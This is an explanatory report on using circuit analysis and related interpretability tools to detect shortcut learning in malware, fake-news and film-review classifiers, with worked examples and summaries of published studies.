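# Using circuit analysis to find shortcuts in trained classifiers

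## Shortcuts, circuits and how a diagnosis is tested

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as malicious or harmless files, or favourable or unfavourable film reviews. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. Developers choose the examples and the training procedure but not the resulting rule, so if several rules fit the examples, the network may learn one they did not want.

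This is usually called shortcut learning. Circuit analysis is one way to look for it. Researchers trace the internal parts of a trained network that produce its answer, then change those parts to see whether the answer changes. Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys that field, including the known faults of its tools.

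### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing on pictures that broke the pattern, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have distinguished them.

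A shortcut is a feature of the input that the classifier depends on and that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in deployment. If the classifier does not depend on such a feature, the data allowed a shortcut that the classifier did not learn. A feature that the classifier depends on and that still predicts the label in deployment is ordinary evidence.

Researchers also define shortcuts in other ways, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no unified formal definition in the field. Some define a shortcut by its failure on new kinds of data, some by its lack of a causal link to the label, and some by its fragility under tiny changes to the input. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, set a stricter condition than the one above. The feature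 must carry information about the label that the intended features lack during training, and it must carry none during deployment.

Shortcuts tend to arise because they are easy to learn. When Li and colleagues trained a network on digits whose colour correlated with their category, the network learned colour almost immediately, and the digit itself became dominant only later. Larger datasets do not reliably prevent this, since the same correlation can hold across millions of examples.

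### Provenance, identity and behaviour

A provenance feature is a trace of where an input came from, such as its dataset, hospital, compiler or signer. An identity feature is a trace of who is involved, such as a name or a person's gender. Behavioural evidence is about what the thing being classified does. Deleting an obvious trace often leaves others that carry the same information. Geirhos and colleagues mention an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men and would have kept doing so without applicants' names, because the names of women's colleges revealed gender.

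Provenance can also be good evidence. Software publishers sign their files with a certificate, a digital credential that ties a file to its publisher. The authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, for instance if the publisher's key is stolen. A file with a revoked certificate is suspicious even before anyone runs it, and for the same reason in use as in the training data. A missing signature is much weaker evidence, because many small developers never sign their programs and an attacker with a stolen or purchased certificate can sign anything.

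Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on whether the trace stays connected with the label where people rely on the classifier, not on the type of feature. Honest labelling is a separate issue, because a product that detects signatures is not the detector of harmful behaviour the buyer wanted, even when the signatures happen to work.

### The parts of a transformer

Most circuit analysis is done on transformers, the type of network used in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and in many text and image classifiers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and images into small square patches. It represents each token or patch as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list, so the list at any depth equals the starting numbers plus all the updates so far. Researchers call this running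 total the residual stream. Because the updates are added together, researchers can remove or replace one and see how this affects the later layers.

The updates come from attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention head copies information between positions in the input. It computes a weight for each pair of positions and gives each position a weighted mix of the information at the others. An MLP layer transforms the information at one position at a time. A classifier then converts the final numbers into one score per label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is one label's logit minus another's. The numbers that the network computes at any one internal point for one input are called activations.

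A circuit is a small set of these components and their connections that causes a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a simple one. Given the sequence A B C A B, many language models predict C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head writes information about each token onto the position after it. A second head then uses that information to find what followed B the first time, and raises the score of C. The second head cannot do this without the first, so an account that named only one would be wrong.

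### Tools that change the network

Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with an example. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and its activations are recorded. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one activation replaced by the same activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark and the model used it.

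Activations can be copied in either direction, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that the two directions test different things. Copying an activation from an input that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose component C responds only when A and B are both active. Restoring A alone then has no effect, because B is still missing, but disrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but disrupting A alone does not break it, because B is still active.

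The second kind of arrangement occurs in real networks. Some attention heads have little effect until another head fails, then take over part of its work. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the replacement made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head could look minor.

A positive result is also limited in scope, because patching exposes only the difference between the two inputs. A pair of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden will reveal the parts of the model that handle which leader is meant, but not the parts that register that the answer should be a country. A good pair for testing a shortcut differs only in the suspected feature. If an unsigned file is also much shorter than the signed one, for example, patching changes both features together, and the researcher can credit the wrong one. The result also may not hold for inputs that weren't tested.

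Patching can also put a network into a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this geometrically for a simple case in which the natural activations of a class fill a disc. A point that takes one coordinate from one member of the class and the other coordinate from another can land outside the disc, and with enough patches some points will. The network's response to such a state may be a poor guide to its behavior on real inputs. Interpretations can also depend on the choice of metric and method, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found in tests of models of up to 6 billion parameters.

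Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a metric. Components add to logits, so a given contribution changes the logit difference by the same amount whatever its starting value, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. However, a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement, which is a reason to inspect the individual logits too.

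Ordinary patching overwrites an activation, which affects everything downstream of it. Path patching confines the change to one connection between two components. It can therefore distinguish a head that acts on the output through a second head from one that acts directly while the second head only amplifies the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Because models have so many connections, researchers have automated the search for the important ones. ACDC tests connections one by one and discards those with little effect. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effect of every connection from two forward runs and one backward run, but its approximation can miss interactions. Both methods measure effects only on the inputs researchers give them.

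Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. A drop in performance shows that the network needed something the component supplied, but not what, because a single activation carries many kinds of information. Finding no drop is even weaker evidence about the component's role, because backup heads may have compensated for its removal.

### Tools that read the network

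A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as which dataset it came from. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the property, or something correlated with it, but not that the network uses that information. As a safeguard, researchers can train a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy comes more from the probe's own capacity than from the network. Researchers can also subtract the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction and check whether the network's behaviour changes. This is a form of ablation and has the same difficulties.

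A probe tests for a shortcut that researchers already suspect. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, can help them find one to test. Single units inside a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. An SAE is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly. Because these features are often easier to interpret than single units, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) searches for dataset shortcuts among them.

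Feature names are not fully reliable. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. A feature can also help reconstruct an activation without affecting the answer. SAEs are useful for finding possible shortcuts that nobody had thought of, but an intervention is still needed to confirm them.

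An attribution graph shows which features were active on one input and how strongly each influenced later features and the output. Researchers build it from a replacement model, in which sparse features replace the MLP layers. This model can match the original exactly on the chosen input, but only if researchers freeze the attention weights at their original values and add correction terms at each layer. When reconstructions fully replaced the MLP outputs in one 18-layer network, the top answer matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph also cannot show why a head attended where it did. The graph is a detailed hypothesis about a single input, which researchers must test in the original network.

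### Present, used, harmful

The tools support claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that the network contains information about the shortcut. A stronger one is that the network uses this information. The claim that matters most to a user is that relying on it causes errors after deployment.

The gap between the first two can be wide. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then probed and patched the same positions. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the patches that held an object, but copying one of these activations from a picture with two objects into a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying activations did not change the answer. The network was a toy and the patching covered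 only 20 pairs of pictures, but the result is enough to show that the layer where a probe is most accurate need not be one where patching changes the answer.

Measurements inside the network cannot establish the third claim by themselves. Whether a shortcut causes errors depends on how often it fails to match the correct label in deployment data.

### An invented malware detector

Suppose a detector gives each file the score 3p + b − 2. Here p is 1 if the file is unsigned and 0 if it carries a signature, b is 1 if the program does harm and 0 if it does not, and a positive score means malicious. In 95% of files p equals b. There are four kinds of file:

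| File | p | b | Score | Verdict | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unsigned | 1 | 1 | 2 | malicious | yes |
| Harmless, signed | 0 | 0 | −2 | harmless | yes |
| Harmless, unsigned | 1 | 0 | 1 | malicious | no |
| Harmful, signed | 0 | 1 | −1 | harmless | no |

The detector is right on the 95% of files where p and b agree and wrong on the other 5%. A developer who saw only its accuracy would probably think it works well.

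The harmful unsigned file scores 2 and the harmless signed file scores −2, a difference of 4 points. Patching p from the harmful file into the harmless one raises the score from −2 to 1, which changes the verdict to malicious. Patching b instead raises it only to −1, which does not change the verdict. The effects are the same size in the reverse direction, where replacing the harmful file's p lowers its score from 2 to −1 and replacing its b lowers it to 1. Provenance therefore accounts for 3 of the 4 points and behaviour for 1. These shares add up to the full difference because the score is a plain sum, which is rarely true of a real network. The patched combinations also occur in the data, where they make up the other 5% of files.

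How much behaviour contributes depends on the metric. It contributes a quarter of the difference in score but none of the difference in verdicts, because the verdict equals p on every file.

Ablation results depend even more on the method used. Suppose half of the files are harmful and half are unsigned. Setting p to zero leaves the score b − 2, which is never positive, so the detector passes every file and its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. Setting p to its average of 0.5 leaves b − 0.5, which is positive exactly when the program does harm, so accuracy rises to 100%. Both are standard ways to remove a component, but the first result suggests that the detector relies mainly on the signature, while the second suggests that the signature causes all its errors.

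The definitions also give different results in this example. Li and colleagues compare pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and agree in the other, and by their measure the detector's bias towards p over b is 1, the highest possible value. Under Tanaka and colleagues' stricter condition, p is not a shortcut feature, because b alone determines the label and p adds no information. The looser definition suits the purpose better, because a real malware detector has to estimate harm from imperfect signs rather than receiving b directly, so the signature does add information during training.

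In use, the detector's error rate is the share of files in which p and b disagree. If that share stays at 5%, so does the error rate. If attackers start signing 40% of their harmful files, the detector will miss that 40%, even though nothing inside it has changed.

### The checks

A single successful patch is weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) looks for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search. Six similar checks apply to every case below.

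To test whether the suspected components are necessary, researchers disrupt them and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. Barez and colleagues express this as 1 minus the ratio of performance after the disruption to performance before it. To test whether the components are sufficient, researchers keep them, replace everything else with reference values, and measure what fraction of the original performance remains. This is more demanding than restoring the behaviour with one patch, because a patched component late in the network already carries the results of earlier components' computations. Small circuits in real networks seldom score perfectly on both tests. Circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour, and some do worse under stricter tests.

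A matched random control repeats each intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen components of the same size. Disabling any twenty attention heads may harm a classifier, so disabling the twenty suspected heads must do clearly more harm than disabling a random twenty to count as evidence that those heads in particular are involved.

The held-out-source test measures the classifier on inputs from a source that contributed nothing to training. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this by leaving out one dataset at a time. The common random split of a single pool of data can't replace this test, because both halves contain the same coincidental patterns. A drop in performance on the new source may not be due to a shortcut, since the new inputs may just be harder.

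Tanaka and colleagues avoided that problem in a special case. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Some algorithms only compare which values are larger, so stretching the values without changing their order cannot alter the right answer. After such stretching, one model's R² (the usual measure of how much variation a prediction explains) fell from 0.85 to 0.23, while a model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change stayed at 0.45. Difficulty cannot explain the first model's fall. Few tasks have a transformation that is known to leave the right answer unchanged, but where one exists, it provides better evidence than a new dataset.

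The next step is to compare circuit analysis with a simpler method. A table of the invented detector's verdicts against file signatures quickly reveals its shortcut, without any circuit analysis. *UNMASK* (2026) turns this idea into a screening test for text classifiers. It takes examples where a surface cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the classifier gives the label associated with the cue more often than it does when the cue is absent. On this kind of test, the invented detector flags every unsigned harmless file and no signed one. Circuit analysis is worth the effort when nobody knows which cue to tabulate, or when the cue is hard to isolate in the input. Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers omit comparisons with simpler methods.

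The last check is to repeat the analysis on a second, separately trained model, because a circuit found in one network may be an accident of its random starting point. If the shortcut reappears, it is more likely to come from the data, in which case the remedy is to change the data.

In this report, a classifier is deployed if its outputs are used to make decisions about real inputs outside research, as when a security product blocks a file or a hospital system reorders a radiologist's queue. A model that anyone can download is called released, since its makers may not know who runs it or for what. A network trained for a paper is a research model, even if it copies the design of a commercial product. Few of the published diagnoses concern a deployed classifier. For the others, claims about errors in use are based on held-out data instead of data from actual use.

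## Malware detectors that read compilers and signatures

Antivirus products often judge a Windows program by static analysis, inspecting the file without running it. This is safer and uses fewer resources than watching the program run. But the file also carries traces of how the program was built, compressed and signed, and several studies have found, without using circuit analysis, that some detectors rely heavily on those traces.

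### Why the traces predict the label

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a routine that restores it in memory when it runs. Malware authors pack their programs to hide them from scanners, and ordinary companies do it to protect their code from copying. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti et al., 2020) found that about 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of harmless ones were packed in a security vendor's data from 2015 to 2018. Packing is therefore weak evidence of malware in practice, but it can be nearly perfect evidence in a training set because researchers often leave out packed harmless programs. Of 30 earlier papers on static detection that the team reviewed, ten did not mention packing and another ten used only unpacked programs.

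Packing also hides traces of the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. Microsoft's compiler leaves recognisable instruction patterns and a Rich header, which records the build tools. Packing scrambles the instructions, and four of the nine packers that Aghakhani and colleagues tested also removed the header from 70 to 80% of files. Certificates correlate with the label because established publishers usually sign their programs and most malware authors do not, though some malware, such as Stuxnet and LockerGoga, has carried valid signatures.

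Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on unpacked harmless files and packed malware. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of new unpacked harmless files and 23.4% of packed harmless files. They then packed the harmless training files with four packers and the malware with five others, and swapped the two groups of packers for the test. Because the classifier had learned to recognise the packer and almost nothing else, its accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on which packers were in which group.

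In February 2019 the same team submitted packed programs to six commercial engines on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs, depending on the engine and packer. One engine flagged 81.5% of harmless programs packed with PELock and 81.7% of malicious ones, so its verdict was almost no help in telling the two apart. The products have probably changed since, but this is the most direct evidence here about detectors that people used.

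*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) finds that static models can still detect malware protected by off-the-shelf packers, which leave parts of the file untouched. Aghakhani and colleagues also find that packed files keep some information a classifier can use, but this information need not concern the program's behaviour. Their classifier relied on the headers of archive files stored inside the programs, and these were more common in harmless programs. When they withheld one packer at a time from training, the false alarm rate on files packed with it ranged from 5% to 83%.

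### Fitting a tree to the classifier

These experiments tested suspicions about packing that the researchers already had. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces TRUSTEE, a tool for examining classifiers of network traffic that can suggest features to suspect. It approximates a trained classifier with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate.

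TRUSTEE first replaces every example's true label with the classifier's prediction. It then draws a random sample, fits a decision tree to part of it and compares the tree's predictions with the classifier's on the rest. It adds the examples where the two disagree back to the pool, so they carry more weight in later rounds. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest agreement with the classifier, and prunes it to the few branches that handle the most examples. It repeats this procedure several times and outputs the tree that agrees best with the others.

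Fidelity is separate from accuracy, because if the classifier calls a harmless file malicious, a faithful tree does too. The tree also gives each feature an importance score, which reflects how much the questions about that feature help to separate the classes.

### From compiler strings to certificates

*Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, May 2026) applied TRUSTEE to malware detectors built for research and trained on Aghakhani and colleagues' files. The main classifier was TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. It took 56,526 features per file, including header fields, byte sequences and short runs of machine instructions.

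The researchers built six datasets of 8,792 files, half of them malware. The malware was always packed, while the packed share of the harmless files rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. For each dataset, they trained five networks, all with accuracy above 90%. They then located the top features in the files and examined the surrounding bytes by hand. The table gives the main results for the three datasets that have full figures. Percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

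| Harmless files that were packed | Usual top feature | Importance | Harmless files with it | Malware with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Compiler string (4 of 5 runs) | 0.43–0.53 | 69% | 8% |
| 40% | Certificate fragment (5 of 5 runs) | 0.46–0.56 | 62–65% | 4–5% |
| 80% | Certificate fragment (4 of 5 runs) | 0.57–0.62 | 66–68% | 4–6% |

The compiler string was "QQSV", four bytes of machine code that can also be read as text. The code saves values from the processor's registers, and it was common in unpacked programs built with Microsoft's tools. In two of the runs, the highest entropy of any section of the file also ranked among the top three features. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, and compressed or encrypted data scores high. The data contained no packed harmless files, so either feature could separate the classes by detecting packing.

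Once 20% of the harmless files were packed, byte sequences from digital signatures became prominent features. Mohammed and Zhang found these sequences next to issuer names, timestamps and the addresses of revocation lists. When every file was packed, packing could no longer distinguish the classes, but signature fragments remained the leading features, so the classifiers still relied on provenance.

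Mohammed and Zhang report the same pattern in XGBoost, a classifier that combines hundreds of small decision trees. When every file was packed, XGBoost's top feature was a certificate fragment in all five runs. For the mix without packed harmless files, its reported top features and their importances match TabNet's to three decimal places in every run. This suggests a copying error, which makes those results less useful as a replication.

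Their main finding is that 85 to 90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. That figure depends on how they sorted the features by hand. They count sequences of machine instructions as behavioural, and such sequences make up seven of the 15 top-three features listed for the mix with 80% packed harmless files. But one instruction sequence in the unpacked mix appeared in 78% of harmless files and only 14% of malware, so it may have been another sign of packing.

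The certificate fragments cannot be the whole explanation either. In the 40% mix, a rule that labeled a file harmless whenever it contained the top fragment would be right about 80% of the time, but the networks were right more than 90% of the time.

The results on a second dataset, EMBER, are harder to believe. In two of three runs, a single feature had an importance of 1, but it was a measure of byte entropy in one run and a Windows drawing function in the other. Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the classifier depends on one feature at a time. It is at least as likely that the trees were too simple to represent a classifier with over 95% accuracy. The study doesn't report fidelity scores, which would help to settle this.

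### Empty space in raw-byte networks

Some detectors take the raw bytes of a file as input instead of a table of precomputed features. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) examined two released networks of this kind, MalConv and BBDNN, in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*. They looked at slack space, the bytes a compiler leaves between sections of a program to keep them aligned. These bytes normally do nothing when the program runs.

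The team scored each byte using integrated gradients, which moves from an empty file to the real one in small steps and averages the output's sensitivity to that byte along the way. They then calculated each region's share of the file's total squared byte scores and averaged this share across files. Slack space accounted for 26% of the total in MalConv and 41% in BBDNN for harmless files, compared with 9% and 11% for malware. The section containing the program's code accounted for about half in every case, so the networks did not ignore it.

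The dataset had only 210 malicious and 210 harmless files, and all the harmless ones came from a Windows 11 system folder. The high score for slack space could therefore reflect how Microsoft builds its own programs. Larger regions also tend to score higher, and squaring removes the sign, so a high share does not show whether the bytes pushed the verdict towards harmless or malicious. Scores of zero for data appended to the end of a file are hard to interpret because BBDNN reads only the first 100 KB, and 283 of the 420 files were longer. Perasso and colleagues, who call the analysis preliminary, did not overwrite the slack bytes to see whether the verdicts changed.

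### A stronger model and a weaker result

A September 2026 audit of a fake-news corpus found that a more capable model relied more on such traces. The corpus pairs 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers are meant to detect whether an article is true, but the publisher almost determines the label. Verma (2026) showed in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* that a classifier given only each article's subject tag made no errors.

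Verma removed the tags, the agency's name and duplicate articles, but a linear model still reached an F1 score of 0.981. (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, and 1 is perfect.) Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights reduced the score only to 0.926. The remaining signal was house style, spread over many words. For example, "said" and weekday names pointed to Reuters, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to the other outlets.

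Verma then trained models on some subject categories, tested them on others, and measured average precision, which scores how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones. The best linear model fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, a loss of 5.2 points. DistilBERT, a transformer with about 66 million parameters, fell from 1.0000 to 0.8711, a loss of 12.9 points, or about 2.5 times the linear model's loss. It did worse than the linear model in all five runs, each with a different random seed. Its F1 score was 0.9995 on validation data from the training categories, so the problem was not visible there.

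Verma's explanation is that the transformer fitted the publishers' style more closely and lost more when that style was less predictive. The test does not isolate style, though, because topic changed at the same time and the genuine articles in both halves came from Reuters. In a second test, on a separate collection of short political statements called LIAR, no model did better than always answering "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words and the training articles over 400, so length may explain some of that failure. Both models were built for research, and the transformer result covers only one architecture.

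### What these methods leave open

A surrogate decision tree can give the same answers as a classifier without using the same computation. Jacobs and colleagues show this with a network that distinguished VPN traffic (sent through an encrypted private connection) from other traffic. Their tree used only three bytes of each input and matched all of the network's decisions on the test data. Those bytes held different fields in the two classes because most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the others had. Yet when they changed all three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble the other class, the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955.

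The network could use many other bytes that carried the same accidental difference. Altering the first 128 bytes reduced the score to 0.398. The tree correctly revealed a shortcut in the data but misidentified the bytes the network needed. So even a high fidelity score for Mohammed and Zhang's trees would not show that the detectors depended on the certificate fragments.

Editing the input is a better test, and it doesn't require examining the network's internals. Aghakhani and colleagues took 2,494 malicious files that their classifier had detected and added byte sequences common in harmless files, without changing what the programs did. After an average of 34 additions per file, 2,483 of the files escaped detection. Mohammed and Zhang could run a similar test by removing the signatures from harmless programs, since a signature is separate from the program's code.

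Editing inputs tests only the traces that someone thinks to edit. An internal intervention could test whether compiler strings, entropy and certificates feed a shared signal inside the network. If they do, ablating that signal should remove the influence of all three, and of related traces nobody has listed. If they act through separate routes, ablating one would leave the others in place, much as changing three bytes left other shortcuts in place in the VPN network.

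Intervening inside a detector could also help show whether it computes evidence of harmful behaviour but gives provenance more weight in its final layers. Researchers could use a probe to look for a candidate signal, then patch it between files that have the same provenance but behave differently. If the signal exists, retraining the last layers might be enough to fix the detector. Otherwise, the developers need different training data or a different input, such as a record of what the program does when it runs.

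Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted whole programs with their own packer, and a classifier trained on the encrypted files still reached 73% accuracy, mainly by using file size and entropy. When they removed those two features and reselected the others on balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Changing the network could not recover evidence of how these programs behave, because the input did not reveal it.

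Patching can mislead here as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch combines two parts of an activation. One part correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other affects the output but is normally inactive. The patch carries information from the first to the second and changes the model's answer by a route the model did not use before. A patch that changes a malware detector's verdict could work the same way, without revealing how the detector normally reaches its verdict.

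## A film-review classifier that judges by actors' names

A film-review classifier is supposed to judge whether the reviewer liked the film, but the names in a review can also predict the answer. Wang and Culotta (2020) give the example of "Spielberg" in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. The name correlates with favourable reviews, although it expresses no approval. A classifier that learned this correlation might label a harsh review of a Spielberg film as favourable.

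Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut based on actors' names in a film-review classifier and traced it through the network. The classifier was a research model that nobody deployed. Because they had created the shortcut, they knew what the analysis should find, which makes the experiment a good test of the method.

### Planting the names

The team further trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to label reviews as positive or negative. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In the training data, the names of "good" actors appeared in positive reviews and those of "bad" actors in negative ones. The model learned this association, and its accuracy fell on reviews where the pairing was reversed.

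A developer could easily miss a shortcut that depends on a rare name. If the name appeared in 0.3% of test reviews and the classifier misclassified all of them, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

Planting the name also removed an ambiguity that real names have. Spielberg's films may be better than average. If so, his name would keep predicting favourable reviews after deployment and would count as ordinary evidence, though not the kind the developer wanted.

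### From the name to the label

The patching experiments used pairs of reviews that differed only in the actor's name, so any change in the logit difference between "positive" and "negative" had to come from the name.

The usual way to express such a result is as a share of the gap between the two runs:

restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose the clean review scores 3 and the version with the other name scores −1. A patch that raises the second score to 1 restores 2 points of the 4-point gap, or 50%.

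Patching suggested that the network processes the name in its first MLP layer. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so specific attention heads late in the network move information from the name's position to the end of the review, where the classifier produces its verdict. These heads shift the score towards the label that went with that name in training.

### Do the heads decide too early?

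Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that these heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the complete review. The claim makes more sense if "before" refers to the order of the text rather than the order of the layers, because the heads are late in the network, and by then every token has passed through most of the layers. In GPT-2, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. If the actor's name is the 20th word of a 200-word review, the activations at that position contain nothing about the remaining 180 words, so any leaning towards "positive" that a head copies from there formed without them.

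The heads attend to the name, and changing the name's activations changes the label. This is evidence that the classifier relies on the name, but it is weaker evidence that the heads bypass the context. How much a head copies from the name depends partly on the activations at the final position, which can reflect the whole review. Other components also contribute to the score, so a strongly worded review can still outweigh the name. For that reason, "premature vote" is probably a better description than "premature decision". To test whether the heads bypass the context, one could keep the text through the name, rewrite everything after it, and see whether the heads' contribution to the logit difference changes.

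### Head-based Token Attribution

If a few heads carry the shortcut, a researcher can ask which words those heads are using. Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) does this by tracing the heads' intermediate decisions back to the input tokens. It is possible because a head's output is a sum with one term for each position it reads. For one head, the contribution of position i to the logit difference is

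c(i) = a(i) × (v(i) · d)

Here a(i) is the attention weight from the final position to position i, and v(i) is the update the head would make if it copied from position i alone. Moving along the direction d raises the "positive" logit relative to the "negative" one, so the dot product v(i) · d measures how strongly that update favours "positive".

The procedure is to select the heads that matter for the label, calculate c(i) for every token, and add up each token's values across those heads. A token with an unusually large total is a candidate shortcut. For example, suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to an actor's name, and copying from the name alone would add 3 to the logit difference, so the name contributes 1.8. The other words receive the remaining 40% and would subtract 0.5 on average, so they contribute −0.2. In total, the head pushes the review towards "positive" by 1.6 because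 of the name.

The formula covers only a head's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers, and it treats the network's final rescaling step as fixed. By the late layers, the activations at a word's position also contain information from earlier words, so a high score at "Spielberg" could partly reflect the phrase before it.

Eshuijs and colleagues report that HTA detects shortcuts effectively. The planted names were a favourable test because a name occupies a few adjacent tokens. If a shortcut were spread over hundreds of common words, as a publisher's house style is, HTA might not give any single token a high score.

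### Switching off the heads

The same heads are a target for repair. Eshuijs and colleagues found that deactivating selected heads reduces the shortcut's influence without retraining. Researchers have also tried a finer repair, editing SAE features instead of whole heads. A head that copies sentiment from a name may also copy it from words like "dreadful", so any evaluation of the repair has to include ordinary reviews as well as those with the planted names.

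The same function may end up in different heads after another training run, so anyone applying the repair would have to find the heads again in each new network.

### A shortcut that nobody planted

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) provides a harder test of this kind of repair. It studies Laya, a released model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a sentence describing when it applies. The model is supposed to choose based on the description. To test whether it did, the researchers moved each name onto another option's description. On 951 synthetic questions, the released model chose the option with the correct name 53% of the time and the one with the correct description 30% of the time.

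As in the actor experiment, a short string of text overrides the evidence that should count, although here the string is an option's name rather than an identity feature. Nobody had planted this shortcut, but the team knew which tokens to suspect. They also did their closest analysis on a version they had trained further themselves, which followed the name slightly more often than the original.

Laya places a marker token in front of each option and reads that option's score there. The researchers tried two repairs. One blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28. The other ablated the heads that contributed most to the shortcut, based on a ranking of heads on different types of question. The table shows how often the model followed the name in the conflict test, and its accuracy when names and descriptions agreed.

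| Intervention | Followed the name | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Block marker-to-name attention | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Ablate top 10 heads | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Ablate 10 random heads | 73.6% | 90.2% |
| Ablate top 40 heads | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Ablate top 80 heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |

Ablating heads worked badly. No single head changed the shortcut rate by more than 9 percentage points, and ablating the top ten had little more effect than ablating ten at random. Ablating enough heads to suppress the shortcut left the model unable to classify reviews. Blocking the connections worked much better because it stopped every head in those layers from copying the name to the marker without disrupting the heads' other functions.

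Patching located the shortcut in the same part of the network. Copying the markers' activations from the run with the original names restored less than 5% of the gap, measured as above, when done before layer 13, and more than 90% when done at layer 19 or later.

So a shortcut that researchers can trace to specific heads, as in the actor experiment, may not be typical. Even when researchers plant the cue themselves, the circuit may not be concentrated in a few heads. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), about ten heads in an 8-billion-parameter model read a planted trigger made of nine word fragments, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.

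Khan and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.01 across all 448 heads) between how strongly a head attended to the name and how important the head was. HTA avoids part of this problem by weighting attention by what the head writes, but its answer still depends on choosing the right heads. Intuition was not much help in choosing them. The team wrote down predictions in advance, including that the model would read names in the first third of its layers, and nine of the 12 they could score were wrong.

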